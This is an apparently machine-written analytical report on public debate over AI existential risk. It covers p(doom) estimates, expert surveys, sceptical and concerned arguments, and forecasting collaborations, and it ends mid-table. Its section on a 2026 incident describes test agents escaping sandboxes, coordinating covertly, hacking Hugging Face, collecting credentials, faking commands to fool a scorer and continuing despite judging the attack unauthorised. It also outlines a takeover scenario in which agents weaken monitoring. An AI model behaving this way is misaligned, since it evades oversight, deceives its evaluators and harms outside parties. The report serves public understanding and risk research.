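# Productive public debate between opposing positions on AI existential risk

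## What is the disagreement about, and who takes part?

Researchers, company heads and politicians disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. Some put the chance at zero, while others think disaster is nearly certain unless AI development changes. The argument is decades old, but it reached the daily news in 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out long computer tasks with little human direction) broke into another company's servers during a test and the heads of several AI firms then asked their industry to slow down.

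It is more useful to call participants "concerned" if they rate the risk as substantial, and "sceptical" if they rate it as negligible or unproven, than to use the current labels. Those are "doomer", for someone who fears the worst, and "accelerationist", for someone who wants to press on, and many participants fit neither.

### Existential risk, misalignment and p(doom)

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The definition includes the second case because people could survive into a ruined future. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 described a superintelligent machine pursuing a goal that looks desirable but turns out to be a "false utopia", in which things essential to human flourishing are permanently lost.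 A war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. In Bostrom's example, a machine instructed to make as many paper clips as possible converts the Earth and then parts of space into paper-clip factories. It harms people because they are in the way, not out of malice.

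Some sceptics think the concept of misalignment is confused. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), by two writers who have spent their careers disputing environmental doom, objects that people call a model misaligned both when it obeys a request to help make a bioweapon and when it disobeys by hacking a website to find an answer. They add that there is no single human will for a machine to align with. This seems right about looser uses of the word, but it doesn't undermine the narrow definition. If an agent breaks into a server that neither its makers nor its users wanted it to touch, we can call that unintended without settling what humanity wants.

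P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The figure is meaningless without a stated outcome and a date. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a range of 10 to 25%, according to the French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), but for very dark scenarios in general and with no date. Amodei may not be the more pessimistic of the two, since his range could include disasters that people survive and has no time limit.

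Different time frames can also make two people seem further apart than they are. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, says there is "zero chance" that AI ends the world by 2030, according to a column in the Financial Express (2026). If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over ten years, about 4 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030, so the two men would differ by about 4 points rather than 10. A person who expects the danger to come only with the systems of the 2030s could agree with both of them.

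Amodei himself dislikes estimating the chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A usable estimate therefore also needs an assumption about how people will behave.

### The concerned case, and where sceptics break it

The case for concern is a chain of claims:

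1. AI systems become more capable than people.
2. Some of these systems pursue aims that nobody intended.
3. People fail to notice this, or fail to correct it in time.
4. The result is irreversible.

Each claim presupposes the ones above it, so the probability that all of them are true is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Someone who gives every step 50% ends up at about 6%, and giving any single step 1% keeps the total from exceeding 1%. A sceptic therefore needs to reject only one claim, and sceptics don't all reject the same one.

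Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the 2026 break-in, gives a fairly concrete version of the chain in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She imagines agents setting up a "rogue deployment", in which they secretly keep themselves running inside an AI firm. They recruit later, more capable models and weaken the systems that should detect them. Meanwhile, the firm hands more and more of its work to these models, until the agents control how it builds AI. By then governments and armies may depend on the same systems. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months of her writing, but claims only that the rest is plausible.

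The computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now head of the start-up AMI Labs, denies that current methods will produce systems more capable than people. In Paris in September 2026, he said that large language models (the technology behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word) are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). He is instead trying to build systems that form an internal model of the physical world, which he thinks can go further than language models. If he is right, the danger is delayed but not removed, so his objection can't by itself support the "zero concerns" about extinction that *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) attributes to him.

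He also argues, as the psychologist Steven Pinker long has, that the wish to dominate is a biological trait and does not come with intelligence. If they are right, a very capable machine might have no reason to take control of anything. People worried about the risk answer that the paper-clip machine has no wish to rule either, but access, money and computing power help with almost any goal, so a system may gather them to achieve its own. There is now a little evidence on this point. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found that some of the agents in the 2026 break-in stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. That is far from domination, but it suggests that a system can accumulate power without a biological drive to dominate.

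Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI failures will show up while they are still small enough to fix. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet: transformative, but not a separate species. In a follow-up, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), they argue that the summer's events support this view, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. They also admit that they were too confident that firms would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. The first admission is awkward for their position, which depends on somebody fixing the failures.

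People concerned about the risk also disagree with each other about correction. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate.

A fourth group objects to the conversation itself. Breakthrough Journal argues that talk of extinction has taken time and attention from the more obvious danger of people misusing AI, and Franzen worries more about humans using it to oppress and kill each other. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term, harmless in its place but "very, very harmful" once it dominates public discussion. This objection doesn't refute any step in the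 argument for existential risk. It also depends on a low estimate of the risk, which needs a separate defense, because few people would call extinction a distraction if its chance really were 10%.

Writers in Breakthrough Journal directly dispute one link in the argument, the claim that the outcome would be irreversible. They cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads. Such a war might still kill hundreds of millions of people or more, and the writers think policy should aim to prevent catastrophes of that kind.

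### From the 2023 statements to the quarrel of 2026

Two open statements brought the argument to a wide public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory adopted the pause. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

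Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of that year were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous AI from them, and that studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

Events in the summer of 2026 changed his mind. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, Meta and Google reported breaches of their own over the following two months, according to the Financial Express. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

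Amodei published his essay days after Coxon resigned. He called for a slowdown rather than a halt, and gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of newer AI, and the Hugging Face attack showed what badly aligned agents do in a group. He proposed that firms first let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Firms in democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and speed, and governments would eventually seek a global arrangement. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

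Other powerful people were already on the opposite side. In July, Huang called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" in an Axios interview (2026) and urged Washington not to let science fiction shape policy. Two days after Coxon resigned, Huang told an investors' conference that alarm about cybersecurity helps that industry sell new products, asking "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Coxon had insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in an August manifesto that people overstate the dangers of AI and that control by a single company or government is the greater threat. President Trump called the fear of rogue AI a hoax and refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

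Almost everyone on this list has money or power at stake. Huang sells more chips if governments restrict AI less, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out. Amodei's company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and some venture capitalists suspect that market leaders want a slowdown to keep their lead. These interests are reasons to check what each person claims, but they aren't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

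### What the Hugging Face incident showed

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack with their safeguards reduced. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

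The agents could discuss them because their sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. Agents used the service to leave notes for each other, found a way to reach the internet through it, and shared the method. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated from outside, found about 1,200 agents on an illicit message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents worked together on the attack on Hugging Face.

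The agents had already found a trick that produced the answer to any task, although Cotra had assumed they were after the answers. They believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts in the investigation, an agent faked a step by appearing to run one command while running another. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so this effort gained them nothing. At least one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but still treated the goal as a reason to continue.

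OpenAI was slow to understand the agents' behavior. One of its teams noticed forbidden messages and internet use in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how much the agents were communicating. The company began shutting down the test only after a security alert on 19 July.

Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries about a more capable swarm with the same inclinations, which he thinks could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months through a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Cotra says the incident "feels like" more than half the way to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. That fraction is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale for measuring how close we are to a takeover.

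Sceptics blame the attack on careless practice. LeCun blames insecure sandboxes, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and that journalists uncritically accepted a story that flatters the industry's products. Breakthrough Journal's writers see little sign that the agents acted of their own volition, and say they cheated because training had rewarded undetected cheating. Narayanan and Kapoor say that known methods would have prevented the attack, but they warn that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026).

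These readings are more compatible than the people who hold them tend to admit. A better sandbox would have stopped the agents, but they would still have looked for a way out. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can pursue aims nobody intended, whether or not they have volition, and some evidence that people are late to notice. Its evidence on whether AI will surpass people is limited to hacking. It provides almost no evidence about irreversibility, because OpenAI did eventually stop the agents.

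### What a productive debate would produce

People who ask for a more productive debate may want the two sides' estimates to move closer together. Narayanan and Kapoor are not hopeful about this. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) has a section on why it is hard to find middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, and another on how hard it is to understand one worldview from inside another.

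A more modest aim is for both sides to understand their disagreement better by finding the crux, the question whose answer would change someone's view of the main question. For LeCun and Amodei, an obvious candidate is whether language models can lead to human-like intelligence, which arguments about sandboxes won't settle.

A debate can also inform its audience without either speaker changing position. For that, listeners need to learn what each side claims and on what evidence. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang would be more credible if he acknowledged other people's fears and said specifically why they should worry less.

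Debate might also produce a workable policy. Narayanan and Kapoor reject much of the case for concern about existential risk but share several proposals with its supporters. They want the law to hold AI firms liable for what their agents do, and standards for how those firms govern themselves. People can support such measures for different reasons, at least until the measures become expensive. A private meeting may be the best place to reach that kind of agreement, but it would leave the public no better informed.

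## Why do experts who see the same evidence give such different estimates?

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked thousands of AI researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study that asked 241 language models the same question, reports that the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

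The researchers mostly read the same papers and use the same systems. Their estimates may still differ because they understand the question differently, because some of them don't know the arguments, or because they started from different assumptions about what is normal. We can test each explanation to some extent.

### How wide the spread is

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have run their survey four times since 2016, writing to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2023 they received 2,778 replies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that about half of these people were asked the general question about extinction or disempowerment, and that their median answer was 5% and their average 16.2%. The average is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

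AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, long before the break-in at Hugging Face. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, but the average rose only to 18.3%. I would trust the average more as a measure of how far opinion moved, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them change their minds.

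Low and high estimates are both common, so a few outliers can't account for the spread. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. But 72% of the respondents wanted more research on AI safety, so Hanania goes too far in concluding that the field can't agree on anything. The respondents did split evenly on speed. When asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one and 34% a slower one.

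### Are they answering the same question?

The survey question combines extinction with "disempowerment", and respondents have to decide what "disempowerment" covers. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, that nobody knows how much of the 5% or 10% stands for extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that destroyed the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors. Two researchers with identical expectations could answer 1% and 15% because one was thinking of extinction and the other of humans losing power.

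Estimates from inside the AI firms are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thought such measures had a 50% chance of being adopted and would eliminate the risk over that period, his overall estimate would be 35%.

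Vague wording does not fully explain the disagreement, because experts also give very different answers to a precise question. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause extinction, or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the replies. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60 to 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number.

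Experts also disagree about milestones that have nothing to do with catastrophe. In a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites, one quarter of experts thought it 81% likely that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. Another quarter thought it 30% likely. Some of the disagreement about risk therefore probably comes from disagreement about how capable AI will become.

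### Does the survey produce its own results?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that somebody will build a machine able to outperform people at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. He says almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather see research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit than a poll about how much to worry.

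Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey because it did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funds from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes existential risk from AI seriously.

Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She also said that she has written at length against the argument that AI will drive humanity extinct. AI Impacts adds that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and Grace values the survey answers because they show this to be false. She doesn't claim that the answers are reliable forecasts.

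Dietterich's complaint about assumptions is fair for the questions he had in mind, but it doesn't apply to the most quoted figure. The three versions of the extinction question cover "future AI advances", "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and AI advances "within the next 100 years". None of them includes an instruction to assume that such machines will exist.

The wording does matter in other ways. In 2023 one of the two narrower versions had a median of 10%, double that of the general one, although a narrower outcome can't be more probable than the general outcome that includes it. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result shows how tentative these estimates were. The answers about timing are even less consistent. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers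 gave even odds of machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but of machines doing the same for every *occupation* only by 2116, although it is hard to see how machines could do all the tasks and not the jobs.

A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues found a larger effect. They first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for probabilities in the form "1 in X". The resulting estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those from people asked the ordinary way. AI Impacts replies that Grace knows of only one such result, and that somebody who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to write a whole number would put 0 or 1, not 5. That is a good defence of the median, but it doesn't show which way of asking gets closer to what people believe, if they have a settled belief at all.

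### Who replies?

Refusals like Dietterich's could also bias the survey. If sceptics decline more often than worried people, the survey overstates the worry. Grace and her colleagues tried to prevent this by offering $50 and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The first mention of human extinction comes on the third page, and 95% of the people who answered anything in 2023 reached the end.

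Their best check was to look only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median was still 5%, so activists who rushed to fill in the form can't be responsible for that figure. But the check can't account for people like Dietterich, who had thought about the subject, disliked the questions and left. In the 2024 edition, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar. That is about 760 people, or 4% of those invited. Most of those invited did not answer, and their views are unknown.

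Self-selection can have a large effect on estimates. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered an adapted version of the same question before the event and gave an average of 50.5%, but they were not a representative sample of the field.

In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name in their own words the one thing about AI that most worried them. Only 3% of the 4,260 who replied named existential risk, while malicious use came first with 11% (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). These results don't necessarily contradict those of AI Impacts, which asked a different question: how probable is extinction? The team thinks that asking for such a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

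The two teams also argue about response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts their rate at 4%. Both figures are right, because 7.6% of the 99,516 people who received an invitation started the survey and 4% ended up in the analysis. Both rates are lower than the 15% that AI Impacts achieved in 2023.

The results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still name fraud or propaganda when allowed only one worry. AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns in a similar order in 2024, when 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in false information and 46% in powerful AI with badly set goals. Still, a real 10% chance that everyone dies or permanently loses control should be a greater concern than deepfakes. I suspect that many researchers give a number when asked but don't otherwise think in those terms.

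### Are sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments?

People who worry about AI often suspect that sceptics have not studied the case for concern. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 answered. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and just under a tenth were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study.

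The respondents rated nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that we can always turn a misbehaving system off and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People who believed that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls the two outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

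Field also asked how well people knew ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence. This idea, which underlies the paper-clip machine, is that systems with very different goals will tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. According to the study's summary, only 21% had heard of the term, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the rest knew a little.

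The respondents who were least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about AI risk. Of those who did not know instrumental convergence well, 41% expected future AIs to be mere tools, compared with 29% of those who did. Knowledge of "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, went with a wider gap on whether we can always just turn an AI off. Of the people who knew that term, 15% thought we can, compared with 41% of the others.

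Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It is just as plausible that the scepticism comes first, since people who are already worried study the arguments, while people who find the idea far-fetched have no reason to learn its vocabulary. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with a survey taken at one moment.

The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (the square of the correlation). The ten or so safety researchers among the 111 respondents could account for a good part of the correlation, since they know the terms and are nearly all worried. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents did not know the term, but 51% agreed that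 drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs.

One experiment in Field's study helps test whether ignorance keeps people calm. Respondents read a short, randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk, and then rated the statements again. If ignorance were the cause, the warnings should have raised their concern. Opinions barely moved, and the type of passage made no clear difference. This is weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people, split across four groups, stayed long enough to be compared.

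The AI Impacts survey provides better evidence because its sample is much larger. In it, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those from researchers who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may make people slightly more concerned, or concerned people may think about it more, but neither effect can explain estimates that range from 0% to 100%. In Field's sample, the most concerned people knew slightly less about the practical side of machine learning, so both sides have gaps in their knowledge.

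Well-informed people also disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in the late summer of 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading firms that it would bring explosive growth. Employees of those firms may have seen systems that outsiders haven't, so the experts may not all have the same evidence. The employees may also have taken the job because they already expected such growth, and they profit if investors expect it too.

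### Two ways to arrive at a starting estimate

Many sceptics begin with past technologies. People predicted disaster from some of them, and many did harm, but humanity adapted to all of them. Under a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has not happened in *n* trials has a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening in the next one. Someone who applies this rule to about a thousand important technologies, none of which ended humanity, would put the chance that AI does so at roughly 0.1%.

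Concerned people more often begin with a model of how AI works. They ask what training rewards, what a capable system would do to reach its goals, and whether anybody could stop it. We earlier described the case for concern as a chain of four claims. Someone who thinks each claim is about two-thirds likely, given the ones before it, would put the risk at about 20%.

Field quotes the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who draws a related distinction between "engineering" and "philosophy" approaches. Researchers who take the engineering approach start from problems that existing systems already have. Those who take the philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that seem implausible given today's systems.

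Both methods have a serious weakness. The record of past technologies is informative only if AI is similar enough to them. Those technologies did not pursue aims of their own, and if AI can, a better comparison might be the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for the less capable one. Nobody could have observed a record that included human extinction either, because there would have been no survivors to observe it. The model depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. Raising the probability of each of its four claims from two-thirds to 90% raises the result from 20% to 66%.

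Some of Field's respondents complained that the warning they had read simply extended a trend line into the future. That can be a fair criticism, but it also applies to the argument that technology will turn out all right because it always has.

### Who has to prove what?

Each side tends to think the burden of proof is on the other. Sceptics see extinction as the extraordinary claim, so they think those who make it should name a mechanism and show evidence for it. Van Erven's complaint about the survey is an example. Sceptics add that nobody can prove a negative, and that demanding proof of safety would have blocked most useful inventions.

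Concerned people answer that the burden of proof is on AI developers, just as a bridge's builder has to show that it will stand. They also say they don't need to describe exactly how AI would cause a catastrophe, since a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will do it. Sceptics can reply that this confidence rests on thousands of earlier games, while nobody has ever played against a superintelligence.

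I think this dispute confuses how likely the danger is with what to do while nobody knows. A burden of proof doesn't help much with the first question. It doesn't follow that the chance is zero because nobody has proved the danger, or 50% because nobody can guarantee safety. The answer to the second question depends on how much harm would come from being wrong in each direction. Even a 1% chance of catastrophe could justify a safeguard with few downsides, but a long halt to AI development would delay medical and economic benefits, so its supporters need a stronger argument. The burden of proof can therefore fall on different people for different policies, even if everybody agrees on the probability.

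### How sound reasoning can widen the gap

Suppose two people start from the estimates above, 0.1% and 20%. Both then accept that some new evidence is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each should multiply their odds by three.

The first person's odds go from 1:999 to 3:999, a probability of about 0.3%. The second person's go from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. They agreed about the evidence and neither made a mistake, yet the gap between their estimates grew from about 20 percentage points to about 43.

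To reach the second person's starting estimate of 20%, the first person would need evidence that is about 250 times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not, because the second person's starting odds were about 250 times higher. Five independent pieces of evidence as strong as the original would almost be enough, since each triples the odds and together they multiply them by 243. The table shows how both people's estimates change as such pieces accumulate.

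| Pieces of evidence, each three times likelier if the danger is real | First person | Second person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 43% | 43 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 87% | 84 |
| 5 | 20% | 98% | 79 |
| 10 | 98% | over 99.9% | 2 |

The two people eventually agree, but for a long time each new piece of evidence makes their disagreement look more hopeless. Midway through the table, the second person may well think the first is refusing to listen. Field considers defensiveness a possible reason why the reading passages changed opinions so little. A more charitable possibility is that the measure was too coarse, since a move from 0.1% to 0.3% would not show up on a five-point scale of agreement.

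In real disputes, people also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Cotra took the attack on Hugging Face as a large step towards a takeover. Someone who blames a badly built sandbox may think such an attack is about equally likely whether or not AI threatens humanity, in which case it should hardly change their estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor even counted the summer's events as evidence for their own view. The pieces of evidence are also rarely independent, so ten reports of agents cheating on similar tests are much weaker evidence than ten separate discoveries.

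It would help if people who argue about AI risk also gave their starting estimate and how much more likely they think a given event is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Large differences in starting estimates come from the choice between reasoning from past technologies and reasoning from a model of AI. If people differ widely on how likely the events are, they can at least argue about them case by case. Loyalty to a group can distort both numbers. Finding out which difference matters most requires having opponents work on the question together, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done.

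## What happens when opponents work through the disagreement together?

An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree, using methods and tests they agree on in advance. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted it as an alternative to the usual exchange of critiques and replies in academic journals, in which hardly anyone concedes a point.

In 2001 Daniel Kahneman published an example of such a collaboration with Ralph Hertwig, a critic of his work, and Barbara Mellers, the arbiter. Kahneman had shown that people often judge a detailed description, such as "she is a bank teller and a feminist", to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, such as "she is a bank teller". Hertwig thought the error depended on wording and would disappear if researchers asked how many women out of a hundred fit each description. The two men agreed on experiments to test this, and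 the results narrowed their dispute but did not end it.

Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, later proposed rules for such projects. Each side has to describe the other's position in terms the other accepts. The two sides then agree on a test they both consider fair, and they publish the result together, whichever side it favours. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues add that a neutral umpire often enforces the rules, and that each side should say beforehand which data would move it towards the other's view.

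Human extinction is hard to study with this method because nobody can run an experiment to settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and includes Tetlock among its researchers, tried to get around this by asking opponents which events in the next few years would change their minds.

### The 2022 tournament

FRI first brought the two sides together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in scored tournaments. The other 80 were experts, including AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

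Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's summary of its arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for being right. It rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, good predictions of what other participants would say about the distant ones, and persuasive explanations. The median estimates still ended up far apart:

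| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The AI figures come from AI experts, and the figures for any cause come from all the experts. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of the world's people die within five years. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, at one point gives 6% and 1% as the estimates for extinction by AI, but those are the figures for all causes together.

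The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for every cause of extinction, and the difference was largest for AI. But the two groups often agreed about AI in the near term. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened before either date.

Some participants blamed the failure to converge on dwindling discussion within the teams, or on how few of the experts knew machine learning well. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many people in the tournament had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. FRI designed its next project partly to test these explanations.

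### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned

The collaboration ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues chose eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1%, explained their forecasts well and worked well with others.

For the concerned side, FRI looked for people likely to put the risk above 10%. It started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and also funded this study, and then searched more widely. The eleven people it found were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

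The sceptics were assigned a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, on why this may be humanity's most important century. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The two sides then argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side. Callers had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes together. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when exchanges became combative.

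FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined more narrowly than most people do. Humanity had to go extinct, or collapse so far that for a million years either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. A future in which AI rules over eight billion living people would not count. This definition affected the estimate of at least one participant, who lowered it from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but doesn't kill everyone straight away.

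### How far did they move?

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
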